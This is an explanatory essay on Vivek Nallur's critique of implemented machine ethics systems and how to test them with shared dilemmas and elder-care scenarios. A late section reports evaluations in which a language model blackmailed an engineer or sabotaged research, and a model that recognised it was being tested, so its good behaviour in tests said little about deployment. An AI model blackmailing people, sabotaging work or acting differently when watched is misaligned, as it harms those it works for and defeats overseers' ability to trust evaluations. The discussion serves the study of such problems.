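# Vivek Nallur on the limits of implemented machine ethics and how to test it

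## What Nallur found in existing machine ethics systems

Vivek Nallur is a computer scientist at University College Dublin. Nallur's personal website lists research interests including computational machine ethics, complex systems and emergence, and names several doctoral students in a Machine Ethics Research Group. Nallur also belongs to a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, on a standard for robots that nudge people's behaviour.

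Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions. A machine can behave well without doing this. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, give the example of a cash machine, which pays out honestly because its programmers wrote it to, although nothing in the program represents honesty. A care robot that weighs a patient's refusal of medicine against the patient's health does need some representation of ethical considerations. Some writers call a machine that makes moral decisions itself an artificial moral agent. Whether any exist is disputed, partly because some philosophers hold that moral agency requires consciousness.

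A machine ethics implementation is a working program or robot that carries out some form of ethical reasoning. Its builders usually start from an ethical theory, a general account of right action. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, explain the main theories using the example of a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. For a consequentialist, she acts well because the outcome is better for everyone taken together. Under utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, people should maximise overall well-being. For a deontologist, she acts well because she follows a duty to help people in distress. For a virtue ethicist, she acts well because her act shows a courageous and benevolent character.

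Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveyed the techniques used to build machine ethics systems and how their builders checked the results. He did so because software already sets ticket prices, reroutes cars and recommends treatments, and a person cannot approve every decision. After a large accident, for example, waiting for human approval could slow the rescue. Nallur found that no system in the survey coped robustly with varied situations or escaped the bias of its designer.

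### The techniques and their limits

An ethical governor is a module that checks each action a machine plans and permits, forbids or replaces it. A rule-based governor does this by comparing the planned action with a list of rules. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues built one in formal logic in 2006 and ran into problems with speed and contradictions, of which faster computers can solve only the first. When rules and situations clash, the logic no longer guarantees how the machine will behave. Nallur's more general worry is that designers must decide beforehand which rules to include, so the machine depends on their foresight. A fixed list of rules is therefore a poor way to make a machine "ethically complete", Nallur's term for one that could deal with every situation and not just those its designer anticipated.

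Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin (2017) developed a later governor with a narrower purpose. It runs on a robot that sits with Parkinson's patients and their carers and intervenes when, for example, the patient starts yelling. Its rules come from medical guidelines and expert reviews.

In constraint satisfaction, the designer lists states of the world that must never occur, and the program looks for actions that avoid all of them. If it finds such an action, taking it is mathematically guaranteed to avoid the forbidden states, which is useful where a breach would do serious harm. In 2008 Arkin used the method in a design for armed robots that would obey the laws of war. Such a robot could also report which constraint had blocked an action. But the laws of war require soldiers to tell military from civilian targets and to keep the harm in proportion to the objective, and these judgements are very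 hard to turn into constraints. Nallur says that no known governor for such a robot could work out whether a response is proportional, and that no experiments show how well these robots choose in difficult situations.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Model checking is a form of it that automatically checks every possible run of the model. In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to an unmanned aircraft that ranks ethical principles. Zhong and colleagues report that these principles include avoiding collisions with people and with manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues proved that the planner always selects a plan that violates no principle or, if every plan violates something, the least unethical one. Verifying four properties took four days. That may be tolerable before take-off, but Nallur argues that an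 aircraft's surroundings and tasks change in flight, and that no model checker could keep up in real time. Nallur also objects that the method assumes one foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The objection about a single plan seems unfair, since Nallur's own comparison table describes the aircraft choosing between conflicting plans.

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a project of Felix Lindner and colleagues (2017). It represents a situation as a causal graph whose arrows run from actions to consequences and never form a loop. Each ethical theory is written as a logical formula, which the program evaluates on the graph. A utilitarian formula permits the action with the best total outcome, while a formula for the Pareto principle permits an action if no alternative brings more good or less bad. The same graph can therefore be used with several theories, and Nallur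 considers HERA much more flexible than other attempts. However, a person has to draw the graph, and the machine cannot revise it in response to new information or a new environment.

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this preparation. The machine adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards its actions bring, and David Abel and colleagues proposed in 2016 that it could learn ethical responses in the same way. They treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a world that changes partly at random and that the machine can only partly observe. The ethical standard is a hidden utility function that the machine has to infer from observation. The designer need not commit to an ethical theory, but someone still has to write the utility function and make sure the machine can observe enough to learn it. Nallur also cites a result from complexity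 theory that computing the correct behaviour may be infeasible even when the machine can partly foresee the future, which limits this approach to fairly simple situations.

Michael and Susan Anderson, with various colleagues, trained programs on the judgements of ethicists. MedEthEx (2006) derived general rules from cases in biomedical ethics by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. When a patient refused a potentially life-saving antibiotic, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, though the nurse could ignore the advice. Nobody tested it with nurses at work. GenEth, the version for elder-care robots, turns sensor readings into a list of true-or-false perceptions, works out which duties each action would satisfy or violate, and ranks the actions with a decision tree learned from ethicists' cases. It can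 handle cases that differ from those it was trained on, but it does not keep learning, so it cannot adapt to changing customs or to a different community. Nallur approves of how the Andersons moved from software to simulated robots and then to real ones.

Four other designs in the survey focus more on how to represent values than on any particular machine. Cointe and colleagues (2016) gave software agents a procedure for judging their own acts and those of others. Berreby and colleagues (2018) used a logic of events to trace what caused what. Serramia and colleagues (2018) treated the choice of norms for a group of agents as an optimisation problem. Stuart Armstrong (2015) designed a utility function for machines that acquire values as they work, so that the machines neither resist nor encourage changes to those values.

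### A robot built on Asimov's laws

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes the system that Nallur examines most closely. The system implements the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories. Under the first law, a robot may not hurt a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless that would break the first law. Under the third, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

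The robot is a NAO, a programmable humanoid about 60 cm tall. Three layers of ordinary control software turn goals ("deliver package") into tasks ("pick up object") and tasks into movements ("move arm up"). Vanderelst and Winfield added a fourth layer with a consequence engine, a simulator that models the surroundings and the robot, including its controller. Every few seconds the engine predicts the result of the planned action and scores it. A predicted breach of a law lowers the score, most for harm to a person, less for disobedience, and least for damage to the robot. If the engine predicts a breach, it interrupts the controller and sets new goals that keep the loss small. The robot then returns to its old goals, unless the world has changed and the engine has had to set another goal.

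The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the scores, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose harm to a person scores −100, disobedience −10 and damage to the robot −1. A person has ordered the robot to walk to a spot where it will be damaged, and that person is now walking towards a separate danger.

| Robot's option | Person harmed | Order disobeyed | Robot damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
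| Carry out the order | −100 | 0 | −1 | −101 |
| Block the person's path | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Stand still | −100 | −10 | 0 | −110 |

The robot correctly blocks the person's path. If a programmer typed −1 instead of −100, the totals would become −2, −10 and −11, and the robot would carry out the order while the person came to harm. If the programmer left out the minus sign instead, the totals would be 99, −10 and 90, and harm to a person would count as a gain. Neither mistake would produce an error message. Nallur calls the robot's ethics extremely fragile because a small change in the code, even a typing mistake, could reverse its priorities.

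A missing minus sign would endanger any safety-critical program, though, and even a simple test would probably expose it. The relative sizes of the penalties are harder to check. With the invented numbers, a plan that broke eleven orders (−110) would score worse than a plan that injured someone (−100), so the program would choose the injury, which Asimov's ranking forbids. This problem comes from adding up finite penalties, not from a single typing mistake, and a tester would find it only by trying a case with many orders.

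Vanderelst and Winfield tested the robot with a second NAO playing the person. According to Zhong and colleagues, the trials covered self-preservation, obedience, human safety and the conflict between safety and obedience, and the robot kept to the laws throughout. In these simple scenarios, the robots travelled to a few locations, some of them dangerous. An earlier, smaller robot with a consequence engine did worse when two stand-ins for people headed for a hole at once. On Robohub, Winfield describes a run in which it saved one of them and another in which it dithered and saved neither. Winfield called that robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

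Nallur presents Asimov's laws as the most straightforward consequentialist framework. In a commentary on the survey, the philosopher William Bauer objected that the laws are duties. They specify what a robot must and must not do, and none requires it to maximise human happiness or the welfare of sentient creatures.

Scoring the laws by predicted outcomes partly answers the objection, as a description of the robot. The engine compares predicted states and picks the least bad, and Tolmeijer and colleagues count the system as an uncontroversial case of consequentialism. A preprint of the design, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), also presents the added layer as suited to consequentialist ethics. Asimov's ban on harm through inaction fits this description too, since a robot cannot respect it without considering what will happen. But the method of choosing does not determine what makes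 an outcome bad. Disobedience lowers the score even when it makes nobody worse off, so that penalty comes from a duty rather than from anyone's well-being. Bauer therefore seems right about the laws, and Nallur about the decision procedure. Zhong and colleagues classify the robot under rules for the source of its ethics and under utility for its way of deciding. Nallur calls the robot consequentialist in the text but lists it as rule-based in a table of techniques.

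When every option breaks a law, a governor that only permits or forbids would forbid them all, but a scoring engine still returns an answer. The quality of that answer depends on the penalties.

### Ten systems on seven axes

Nallur proposes seven axes for comparing implementations. Two cover whether the builders tested the system with users and whether they tested it in simulation. Two more cover how the system represents actions and ethical values. The other three cover whether it takes the point of view of one agent or several, whether it keeps learning, and whether outsiders can download it. The table below omits the axes on representation and point of view, which call for descriptions more than a yes or no, and adds a column for the web addresses in the survey's appendix.

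| System | User study | Simulation | Continuous learning | Marked as available | Address given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth (Anderson and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| HERA (Lindner and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patient–carer robot (Shim and Arkin) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Asimov robot (Vanderelst and Winfield) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Logic of events (Berreby and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
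| Reinforcement learner (Abel and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judging agents (Cointe and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Choice of norms (Serramia and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Aircraft planner (Dennis and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Value-acquiring agent (Armstrong) | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Three of the ten systems had user studies, five had simulations and four had neither. Nallur marks six as openly available but gives addresses for only four. He notes in the appendix that the software for the other two, the Asimov robot and the judging agents, could not be found. Only Armstrong's system learns continuously, and it had no user study, simulation or public code. Nallur marks Abel's reinforcement learner as not learning continuously, presumably because it works out its behaviour before use.

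These entries record whether a system was tested but not how it did. The axes also have no place for proof, so the aircraft planner looks as untested as a system that was only sketched, even though Dennis and colleagues spent four days verifying it. Nallur might fairly reply that a proof about a model is weak evidence of how patients or passengers would fare, but that is a reason to list proof separately rather than omit it.

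### Checking the diagnosis against other surveys

Nallur's survey covers ten systems that he chose himself, which is a weak basis for judging the whole field. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe the survey as a qualitative analysis of selected prominent works, not a systematic review.

Tolmeijer and colleagues did search systematically, querying eight databases and following up related work. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines and sent their classifications to the papers' authors for correction. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proof. The field had no benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method for comparing systems) and no consensus on what the correct output would be. Papers rarely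 came with source code, which suggests that Nallur's ten were better documented than most. About three in four implementations needed a person to prepare the input by hand, so they could not have acted on a real situation unaided.

This supports Nallur, but the evidence is not wholly separate because the two surveys cover some of the same papers. They also classify some systems differently. Tolmeijer and colleagues treat proof as a form of evaluation, and they count two of Nallur's four untested systems, the aircraft planner and Armstrong's agent, as evaluated. Nallur credits the HERA project with a user study and a simulation, while Tolmeijer and colleagues record no evaluation in the 2017 paper by Lindner that they classified. The two surveys may cover different papers from that project.

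Tolmeijer and colleagues also partly defend the builders. A test needs a right answer to compare with, and ethics has no fully reliable source for one, because majorities have approved of slavery, experts disagree with one another, and the law does not cover most everyday conduct. A few worked examples may be enough for a mainly theoretical paper. But they do not think the difficulty excuses the field as a whole, since people largely agree about ordinary situations, and a machine confined to those could be tested meaningfully.

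Reinforcement learning has produced more machine ethics work to test since 2020. Vishwanath and colleagues started from 605 search results and kept a few dozen papers (they give the number as 62 in one place and 48 in another). The number of papers per year rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023. Many of the papers report experiments, but few teams shared a test setting, and most compared their system with a version that had no ethics. That comparison shows that the ethical component has an effect, but not that it works better than another team's. Two papers used a game of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Another group of papers, all from one team, used a game about putting rubbish in a bin. Only problems about sharing resources fairly were widely used. Vishwanath and colleagues call systematic evaluation and benchmarking an open problem.

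Zhong and colleagues cover a wider range of methods. They find that most systems that learn from examples now come with some evaluation, often a comparison with human judgements, but nearly half of the papers that start from an ethical theory or a set of rules have none. The differences between the two surveys' figures are not evidence of a trend, because Zhong and colleagues do not count a worked example as an evaluation, include many of the older papers, and do not claim to be exhaustive. They judge that recent efforts have made "small strides". Researchers have published shared datasets and simulators, and those who work on learning systems have begun to use the datasets, but many of the new resources are not yet widely used.

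The other surveys are less helpful for assessing Nallur's complaint about testing with people. They record comparisons with the opinions of experts or the public, but none counts trials with the patients, carers or passengers who would have to live with a machine's decisions. Asking online volunteers whether an action is acceptable is much cheaper than putting a robot in a care home, but it doesn't test how the robot's decisions affect the people there.

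## Testing machines with shared ethical scenarios

Builders most often test a machine ethics system with a dilemma, a situation in which every available action sacrifices something of moral value. Nallur calls these test cases whetstones, a word that suggests they sharpen a machine's ethical reasoning as well as test it. The 2020 survey lists four in common use.

The most popular scenario is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it onto either of two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. In the burning room, which Abel and colleagues proposed, a robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object, with no time to find out how much the object matters to its owner. In the lying dilemma, from the HERA project, a health-care robot discovers it can get a patient to exercise by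 lying and causing guilt. The question is when a good outcome would justify the lie. In "cake or death", which Armstrong devised, a robot chooses between baking a cake and killing someone. The right choice is obvious, but Armstrong showed that a machine still acquiring its values could manipulate those values to avoid a hard choice, and so keep reaching the wrong answer.

Nallur argues that dilemmas give engineers a neutral and objective test, because a tester can give any machine the same case, whatever theory or technique it uses. Critics may say that the four cases cover few kinds of work and reflect the biases of the technologists who use them. Nallur proposes adding dilemmas from more domains to address this. Critics may also say that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test. Nallur replies that engineers need some objective way to evaluate their work, and that they will keep using dilemmas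 until somebody proposes an alternative.

That reply explains why engineers use dilemmas, but it does not show that dilemmas measure ethical reasoning. Even if a case is neutral between ethical theories, the marking depends on which theory the tester holds. A utilitarian might pass a robot that lies to its patient, while a deontologist fails it. A tester therefore needs either a case with an agreed answer, such as cake or death, or a way to use the results without marking them right or wrong.

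### Seven scenarios for elder-care robots

Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, chose the second course. They found no evidence that commercial elder-care robots could reason about ethics, and guessed that this was because manufacturers had no agreed standards. They left out problems they thought engineering could not solve, such as robots leaving old people isolated, and concentrated on conflicts between the people around a robot. They developed the scenarios from the research literature and informal discussions with care workers, elderly patients and relatives. They give no details of these discussions, so it is hard to judge how typical the scenarios are.

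The set covers three kinds of robot. A telepresence robot is a video phone on wheels that a remote caller can steer, a monitoring robot watches a patient for signs of trouble, and an assistive robot helps with daily tasks.

| Scenario | Robot | Situation | Values in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telepresence | A caller steers the robot into a common room where some patients may not want to be seen | Privacy and autonomy |
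| 2 | Telepresence | The patient receiving the call is visiting a bedridden patient who does not want to be seen | Privacy and autonomy |
| 3 | Telepresence | The patient receiving the call has a visitor in the bedroom | Privacy and autonomy |
| 4 | Monitoring | The monitored patient goes into a bedridden patient's room | Privacy and well-being |
| 5 | Monitoring | The robot, kept at a distance at night, sees what may be an abnormal movement | Privacy and well-being |
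| 6 | Monitoring | The patient tells the robot not to follow into the bathroom | Autonomy and well-being |
| 7 | Assistive | The patient does not take a medicine after a reminder | Autonomy and well-being |

Sometimes the conflicting values belong to the same person. In scenario 5, the sleeping patient has refused close-up filming, and going nearer would protect their health but intrude on their privacy. Ramanayake and Nallur also add a fourth value, availability, by giving the robot a low battery. In scenario 6, it could recharge while the patient is in the bathroom, but it would then be away if the patient fell.

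No scenario comes with a correct answer. Ramanayake and Nallur think that several courses of action may be justifiable, and that the best one depends on the context and the care home's policies. In scenario 1, a home where doctors use the robot for consultations might want to let the caller go anywhere, while a home that uses it for family calls might put other patients' privacy first. The scenarios are meant to show a home how a robot resolves such conflicts before the home buys it, so that its behaviour surprises nobody. The set is therefore a way to describe robots, but it lacks the scoring method of a full benchmark.

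### Whether to follow the patient

Scenario 4 shows how much context matters. The robot follows a patient around the home and analyses video for anything unusual. The patient visits a bedridden patient in that person's room. If the robot goes in, it films someone who is not its patient in a place that should be private, but if it stays outside, it cannot monitor its own patient and could miss an emergency.

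A robot that put privacy first would stay outside even if the patient did not come out for hours, while one that put well-being first would follow at once. Ramanayake and Nallur also describe a compromise, in which the robot waits about as long as a visit usually lasts and then goes in to check, because the risk to the patient grows the longer it waits. Poor physical health, failing memory or signs of worsening mental health increase that risk further.

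Suppose a visit usually lasts 40 minutes (the numbers are invented). The robot might wait 40 minutes for a healthy patient but only 15 for a frail and confused one. If it can call a care worker, it could do so when the time is up and stay outside, which would protect both patients. But care homes buy these robots partly to reduce their staff's work, and an unnecessary call could take a care worker away from someone in greater need. So the robot might call early if a care worker were free and two minutes away. If the only one on duty were busy with an ill patient, it might wait longer before calling, or look for itself.

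A tester could learn more from these variations than from asking once whether the robot goes in. People can disagree about how long it should wait, but a robot that waited longer for a frail patient than for a healthy one, with everything else the same, would be wrong whichever value took priority. A tester could therefore score these comparisons even though the scenario itself has no right answer. Ramanayake and Nallur do not propose scoring the scenarios this way, but their account of what should change the decision would support it.

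They warn manufacturers against treating the list as an easy way out of their wider responsibilities. A robot that copes with all seven scenarios has shown only "some limited type of ethical capabilities". But they think that enough scenarios could show whether a robot's behaviour would be acceptable in the real world, though they do not say how many would be enough. They invite philosophers, roboticists and others to help build a community collection of scenarios.

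### The case against measuring ethics with dilemmas

The philosopher LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. Philosophers invented them to elicit people's intuitions and find what explains them. Most people think it permissible to switch a trolley from a track with five people to a track with one, but not to push someone off a bridge to stop it, although one person dies and five survive in both cases. Foot used the contrast to examine the ethics of abortion, on the view that people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys. If someone has these intuitions, the comparison may show what explains them, but it does not establish which action is right. LaCroix holds that a dilemma has no right answer by design.

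Researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks therefore have to get the answers elsewhere, usually from surveys. LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people chose who should die in unavoidable crashes of self-driving cars. It had collected nearly 40 million data points when the results appeared in 2018. Some of its creators then proposed using the data to automate such decisions. A car that scored well on this benchmark would match the average player's choices, but its manufacturer might advertise it as ethical. LaCroix accepts that the data would be the right tool if there were no moral facts and public acceptance were therefore the closest measurable thing to ethics, but objects that many researchers present the data as a measure of something more.

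LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue more broadly that no benchmark could measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare outputs with. An ethical ground truth would require moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. If there are none, the benchmark measures preferences or conventions. Even if moral facts exist, no dataset can cover the endless rare situations that arise in real life. A machine making moral decisions may hurt someone when it meets an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program can at worst lose the game. They would instead ask how well a system fits a stated set of values, and would specify whose values those are.

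The argument from rare situations seems to prove too much. No driving test covers every road, but passing one is still some evidence that a person can drive. The argument does count against calling a system ethical because it passed a finite test. The argument about ground truth is likewise strongest against that label. It does not rule out testing whether a robot said to follow utilitarianism chooses the best outcome, and LaCroix allows in an earlier paper that dilemmas could validate machines if philosophers had settled on a correct theory.

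Both papers quote a line from Nallur's 2020 survey about counting an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. LaCroix and Luccioni present the line as Nallur's own suggestion, but in the survey it describes what many builders do. The criticism is still relevant because Nallur goes on to defend the practice.

The elder-care set avoids much of this criticism. Its scenarios have no marked answers, so nobody has to present a survey result as a moral fact. They describe events that could happen in a care home on an ordinary day, and a home that compares a robot's choices with its own policy is doing roughly what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend. But following the policy is not enough if the policy is bad. The bedridden patient in scenario 4 has a stake in the decision and may have had no say in the home's rules. Rare situations also remain a problem for the hope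 that enough scenarios would show how a robot behaves in the real world.

Ramanayake and Nallur cite LaCroix's 2022 paper to support using dilemmas to identify a machine's ethical capacities and biases, but the paper only partly supports this use. LaCroix allows that dilemmas might serve as a proxy for what researchers want to know, but stresses that the proxy must represent it and that researchers must know what they are measuring.

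### What a usable benchmark would need

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026), want the field to build shared benchmarks, but think it has focused too much on dilemmas and too little on basic competence. Most people thinking of buying a household robot would care more about whether it will leave its task to stop a child falling downstairs than about how it would handle a trolley problem. The paper describes four challenges in designing a benchmark.

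A designer must first decide which ability to test. A chatbot makes a moral judgement when it recognises that creating revenge porn is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses a request to create it. A system could recognise the wrong and still fail to refuse. The designer must also decide who will act on the output, because the right action for a person may not be right for a machine. In one standard example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could save his life by breaking into Carla's house to take hers. A machine that considers this case is advising Hal rather than acting itself.

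The third challenge is to specify which features of a situation should count and how the machine should detect them. Dennis and colleagues also want machines to explain their decisions, partly because people can respect a decision they disagree with if they know the reasons for it. The last challenge is the lack of a single correct answer. They suggest a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable outcomes and perhaps score the quality of the explanation.

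The elder-care scenarios do fairly well on the first two points, since they concern what the robot itself will do. They name the values at stake and allow for different answers, but they set no limits on what is acceptable. Their main weakness is that they are not ready for a computer to use. Dennis and colleagues call the set structured but informal and say it needs more work first. A reader learns from the text that the person in bed wants privacy, but a robot at the door would have to work this out from its sensors or ask. A usable version would have to supply that information as sensor readings or in a simulation.

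Another set, a 2018 collection that Dennis and Slavkovik helped to produce, consists of crowd-sourced examples in ordinary language that nobody had checked for usefulness. Reinforcement learning researchers have built environments that a program can run in, including fifteen text adventure games with moral annotations and a simulation of sharing out electricity. Dennis and colleagues know of no machine ethics set that anyone uses outside the team that made it, though they did not search systematically. Zhong and colleagues are a little more hopeful about the use of shared datasets. Four years after Ramanayake and Nallur asked for a community collection, Dennis and colleagues were asking for much the same thing. In *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, a set of slides for a 2025 workshop, Dennis suggested categories for the collection, including privacy, trade-offs between values, and breaking rules.

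### Moral benchmarks for language models

Researchers who study large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, have produced many more moral benchmarks. These are easier to run because the tester only has to send the model a written question. DailyDilemmas, which Dennis and colleagues describe, resembles a much larger version of the elder-care set. It contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas written by the language model GPT-4. Each offers two actions and lists the people affected and the values behind each action, drawn from a collection of 301. The dilemmas have no right answers, but a model's choices show which values it tends to favour. DailyDilemmas compares these preferences with the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models. It also reports that instructions to the model had only a limited effect on its priorities.

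DailyDilemmas shows that a test can be computer-readable without marking any answers as correct. But it records a model's choices in written scenarios that already state the options and relevant facts. Dennis and colleagues say that benchmarks for language models mostly test judgement in this way, and do little to assess the model's reasons or what happens when a system acts on its answers.

Results can also go out of date quickly, because companies change a model's training, safety rules and hidden instructions while keeping its name. A score from one month may not describe the model people use the next. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and settings, saving the outputs, and repeating the test to measure how much the behaviour has changed. A care home would need to do the same when its robot's software is updated.

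### Whether good results carry over

Whetstones can improve machines as well as test them only if practice on the test cases helps in other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases.

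The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the figure only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the figure fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This worked as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an audit that covered other situations.

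These are one company's experiments on its own language models, and a care robot with fixed rules does not learn this way. Its programmers could still write a rule for each of the seven published scenarios, and the robot would then pass without being better prepared for a new one. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. A community collection would face the same risk if every scenario were public, so its organisers would need to keep some private for testing.

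Hidden scenarios would help less with a machine that can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, often showed signs of recognising tests. According to the news site Transformer, the evaluator Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was therefore not substantial evidence about how well aligned it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A simple rule-based governor cannot recognise a test, but a care robot that ran on a language model might. It could then wait outside the bedridden patient's door during the trial and behave differently once the home had bought it.

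## Whether to choose an ethical theory first, and what machine ethics can deliver

Shared scenarios can show how a machine resolves a conflict between values, but its builders still have to decide what it should base its reasoning on. Nallur gave different answers to this question in the 2020 survey and in 2023.

### Weighing several theories

Moral philosophers have not agreed on an ethical theory. In 2020, Nallur thought this need not be a bad thing, because different theories may be right in different situations. A machine could hold several theories and give each a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how much confidence to place in it. The machine would adapt to a new context by "simply updating credence in theories" and stay consistent within each context.

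Nallur took this idea from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a version of it as the default way to act when a person is unsure which theory is right. Under each theory, every option has a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

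Suppose a caller wants to steer a telepresence robot, with its camera on, into a care home's common room where one resident does not want to be seen. The robot has credences, invented for this example, of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory with a strict duty to respect privacy. Utilitarianism favours the camera because most people in the room would enjoy the call.

| Option | Utilitarian rating | Deontological rating | Weighted total |
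|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Camera off | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |

The robot turns the camera off, even though it gives more credence to the theory that favours leaving it on, because the choice matters more under the deontological theory. If its credence in utilitarianism rose to 0.8, the totals would be 8.0 and 5.6, and the camera would stay on.

This only works if both theories use the same scale, and deontology gives a programmer no basis for entering 12 rather than 120. With 120, the camera would go off even if the robot's credence in deontology were only 0.1. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, call such a result fanatical, because a theory with little support determines the outcome.

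For theories that only rank the options, MacAskill proposes letting the theories vote, with votes weighted by credence. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried one voting method, the Borda rule, on data from the Moral Machine experiment and found that it seemed effective on average. But Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods which avoid comparing the theories' stakes, including the Borda rule, can lead to a series of choices that together turn out worse, by the standards of every theory involved, than the opposite choices would have.

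Updating credences is also difficult. Szabo and Modgil imagine a small firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a hospital's insulin, in a country under blockade. Saving the insulin would save more lives if the blockade lasts, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict this reliably. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the robot's credence in utilitarianism when it rates the insulin room, but not when it rates the patient's room. They prove that a robot working this way can reject an action that all its theories rate above the alternative, even though the method seems sensible. They compare this result to Simpson's paradox in statistics, where a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it shows that robots should ignore context.

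### Asking the people affected

Nallur's 2023 proposal does not use credences. It appears in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, in which Nallur, Dennis, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu set out three positions and look for common ground. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, build machines that reason in formal logic.

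A stakeholder is anyone affected by a machine's decision. Nallur proposes that when ethical principles recommend different actions, the machine should follow the principle that its immediate stakeholders prefer in that case. It would store these preferences in advance for use when it has no time to deliberate.

Nallur's example is the camera on a telepresence robot. A caregiver may need access to a patient who is in the bedroom and expects privacy. A deontological program and a utilitarian one may reach different answers. Under Nallur's rule, the robot would check what the people involved prefer in such a case. A patient might accept the camera for a doctor's call but not for a relative's. Nallur reports that medical experts and caregivers say specific, measurable features of a case decide which value should come first.

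Nallur also gives an engineering reason for machines to keep several ways of reasoning. People and infrastructure adapt to the machines around them, so a society that commits to one kind of ethical reasoner may find it expensive to replace. A machine that can switch between methods could adopt a better one later. It could also set a rule aside for someone's benefit, as people sometimes do. HERA already includes several ethical theories, but the user chooses between them, so Nallur thinks it reveals little about what a robot would do by itself.

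Credence is how likely someone thinks a theory is to be right, while a preference is what they want. A resident can want privacy without having any view on deontology. Later in the joint paper, Nallur describes a version that fits such a resident better, in which the robot predicts the results of its possible actions and compares them with both its principles and the outcomes its stakeholders prefer.

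The change from 2020 is smaller than it looks, because in the survey Nallur already called for machines whose decisions society would accept. Bauer (2020), in *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, called Nallur's approach "rather descriptivist", meaning that it involves finding out which values people hold and building those into machines.

### Choosing a theory first

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu start from the claim that any artificial agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Their solution has four steps:

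1. Choose an ethical theory, or several, and a more specific code that falls under it, such as the laws of war. Write these in a formal logic that can express what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden.
2. Automate the reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs.
3. Build the reasoning into the operating system, so that all the machine's software has to comply. Safeguards that covered only obviously dangerous actions would be quicker to build, but they could miss unforeseen behaviour, and hackers might get around them.
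4. Install the result in a machine. Each action is then the conclusion of a proof or formal argument that another program can check line by line.

They give the example of a freight yard staffed by robots. The company chooses the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an agent to cause harm as an unintended side effect of preventing something much worse. When a runaway train is about to destroy five robots, another robot concludes that it is permitted to divert the train towards one, and flips the switch.

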